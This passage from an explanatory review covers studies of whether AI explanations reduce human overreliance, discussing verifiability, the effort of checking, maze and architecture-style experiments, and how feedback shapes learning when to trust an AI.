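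They then reread earlier experiments with this in mind, listing 29 combinations of task and explanation. In five, people with explanations did better than either the AI or people alone, and in all five the explanation let people check the answer. The tasks included trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia articles, and mazes. In three others, people also did better than either alone, but they did so with just the recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. Most of the remaining explanations were feature scores for tasks such as predicting reoffending, where nothing on the screen can show whether the answer is right.

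The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations let people check the model's answer. A fairer test would be to classify the explanations before running the experiments.

### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the benefit of checking an answer against the effort it takes, and that accepting a wrong answer can be a reasonable way to save effort.

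A made-up example shows how this works. A right answer earns 10 cents, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting everything earns 8 cents on average, so correcting all the AI's mistakes is worth 2 cents more. The table expresses effort in cents too:

| | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of solving the maze | 1 | 5 |
| Effort of tracing the AI's route, then solving the maze if the route is wrong | 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.5 |
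| Worth checking without a route? | Yes | No |
| Worth checking with a route? | Yes | Yes |

On the easy maze, people check with or without the explanation, so the explanation can't reduce overreliance. On the hard maze, they check only if they are given the route. If the route were so tangled that tracing it took effort worth 3 cents to them, they would stop checking. If a right answer earned 30 cents, they would solve even the hard maze without help.

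Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas in five experiments, in which 731 people looked for the way out of mazes with a simulated AI. On hard mazes, people who saw the AI's route highlighted accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only its answer, but on easier mazes the highlighting made little difference. The difficulty of the explanation and the size of the bonus also affected overreliance. Earlier researchers had reduced overreliance by forcing people to engage, for instance by making them answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, but in these experiments a good explanation was enough to reduce it.

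Mazes suit this theory unusually well because anyone can tell whether a route is valid, while a loan officer can't check in the same way whether an applicant will repay.

### What the theories imply for highlights

The effort and verifiability theories both predict that feature scores will help little with tasks such as predicting income, because the scores don't make the answer any easier to check. The effort theory also predicts that even a perfectly checkable explanation won't reduce overreliance on an easy task, and that a bigger reward will make people more careful even if the explanation stays the same. Verifiability alone gives no reason to expect either result, although Fok and Weld accept that motivation and mental effort also play a part.

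The experiments on chatbot answers give each theory some support. Most participants who could open links to sources never did, which suggests that checkable explanations don't help when checking seems like too much trouble. Colour-coding facts made students faster but worse at catching errors, so the colours probably made it easier to match facts but not to check the answer.

Fok and Weld make a similar distinction. For a factual question, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source can be enough to show whether the answer is right. But when a model judges whether a review is positive, the highlighted words may look reassuring even if the model has misread the review.

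Attribution scores point to the text the model relied on, so they help people check an answer only when that text also shows whether the answer is right. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness much less important than verifiability. A supporting passage would help the reader just as much if the model had never used it, and a search for passages that contradict the answer might help more.

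A faithful score can still expose a serious flaw, such as a cancer diagnosis that depends on a mark outside the lung. But the diagnosis may be right anyway, so the doctor still has to examine the whole scan and saves no time. The effort theory suggests that scores would be most useful in long documents, where they replace a tedious search, and in decisions important enough for people to read the highlighted text. Neither paper tested this with attribution scores from a language model.

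### What people learn from explanations

Explanations might also affect how well people work later without AI. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. After a test without help, each person classified 12 buildings with one of four kinds of support, then six more alone. The AI's advice was always right, but one group saw GPT-4o explanations that described features of the wrong style.

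| Support | Accuracy with support | Later accuracy alone | Improvement since the first test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 13.8 |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 13.7 |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 11.2 |

These figures offer little support for the paper's conclusion that wrong explanations damage people's later work. People who had seen wrong explanations later scored nine points lower than people who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of that gap existed before anyone saw an explanation, since the two groups improved by similar amounts. People who had seen wrong explanations also did better afterwards than people who had never had AI advice.

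The evidence of harm to people's understanding is stronger. Participants described each style in their own words, and ChatGPT scored the descriptions for accuracy. People who had read wrong explanations scored 54.6%, significantly lower than the 62.4% scored by people who had seen only the advice. So someone could pick up a false idea from an explanation while still getting the answers right, and might not notice until a case came up where it mattered.

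People can also learn when to trust an AI, provided they find out whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case, and the typical experiment had 30 cases and no practice. Berger and colleagues then compared the experiments that showed people explanations:

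| Experiments with explanations | Effect compared with the better of people or AI alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible because, for example, the imaginary system that highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong would help only users who had seen enough results to spot the pattern.

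But the estimate with feedback comes from only 24 effects, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. In the earlier experiment on persuasive explanations, people got feedback and explanations still didn't improve their accuracy. The outcomes were hard to predict, and Berger and colleagues note that such noisy feedback makes learning difficult.

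Real reviewers may get feedback that is late or incomplete as well as noisy. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether overriding a refusal was right, and will rarely learn whether it was right to accept one.
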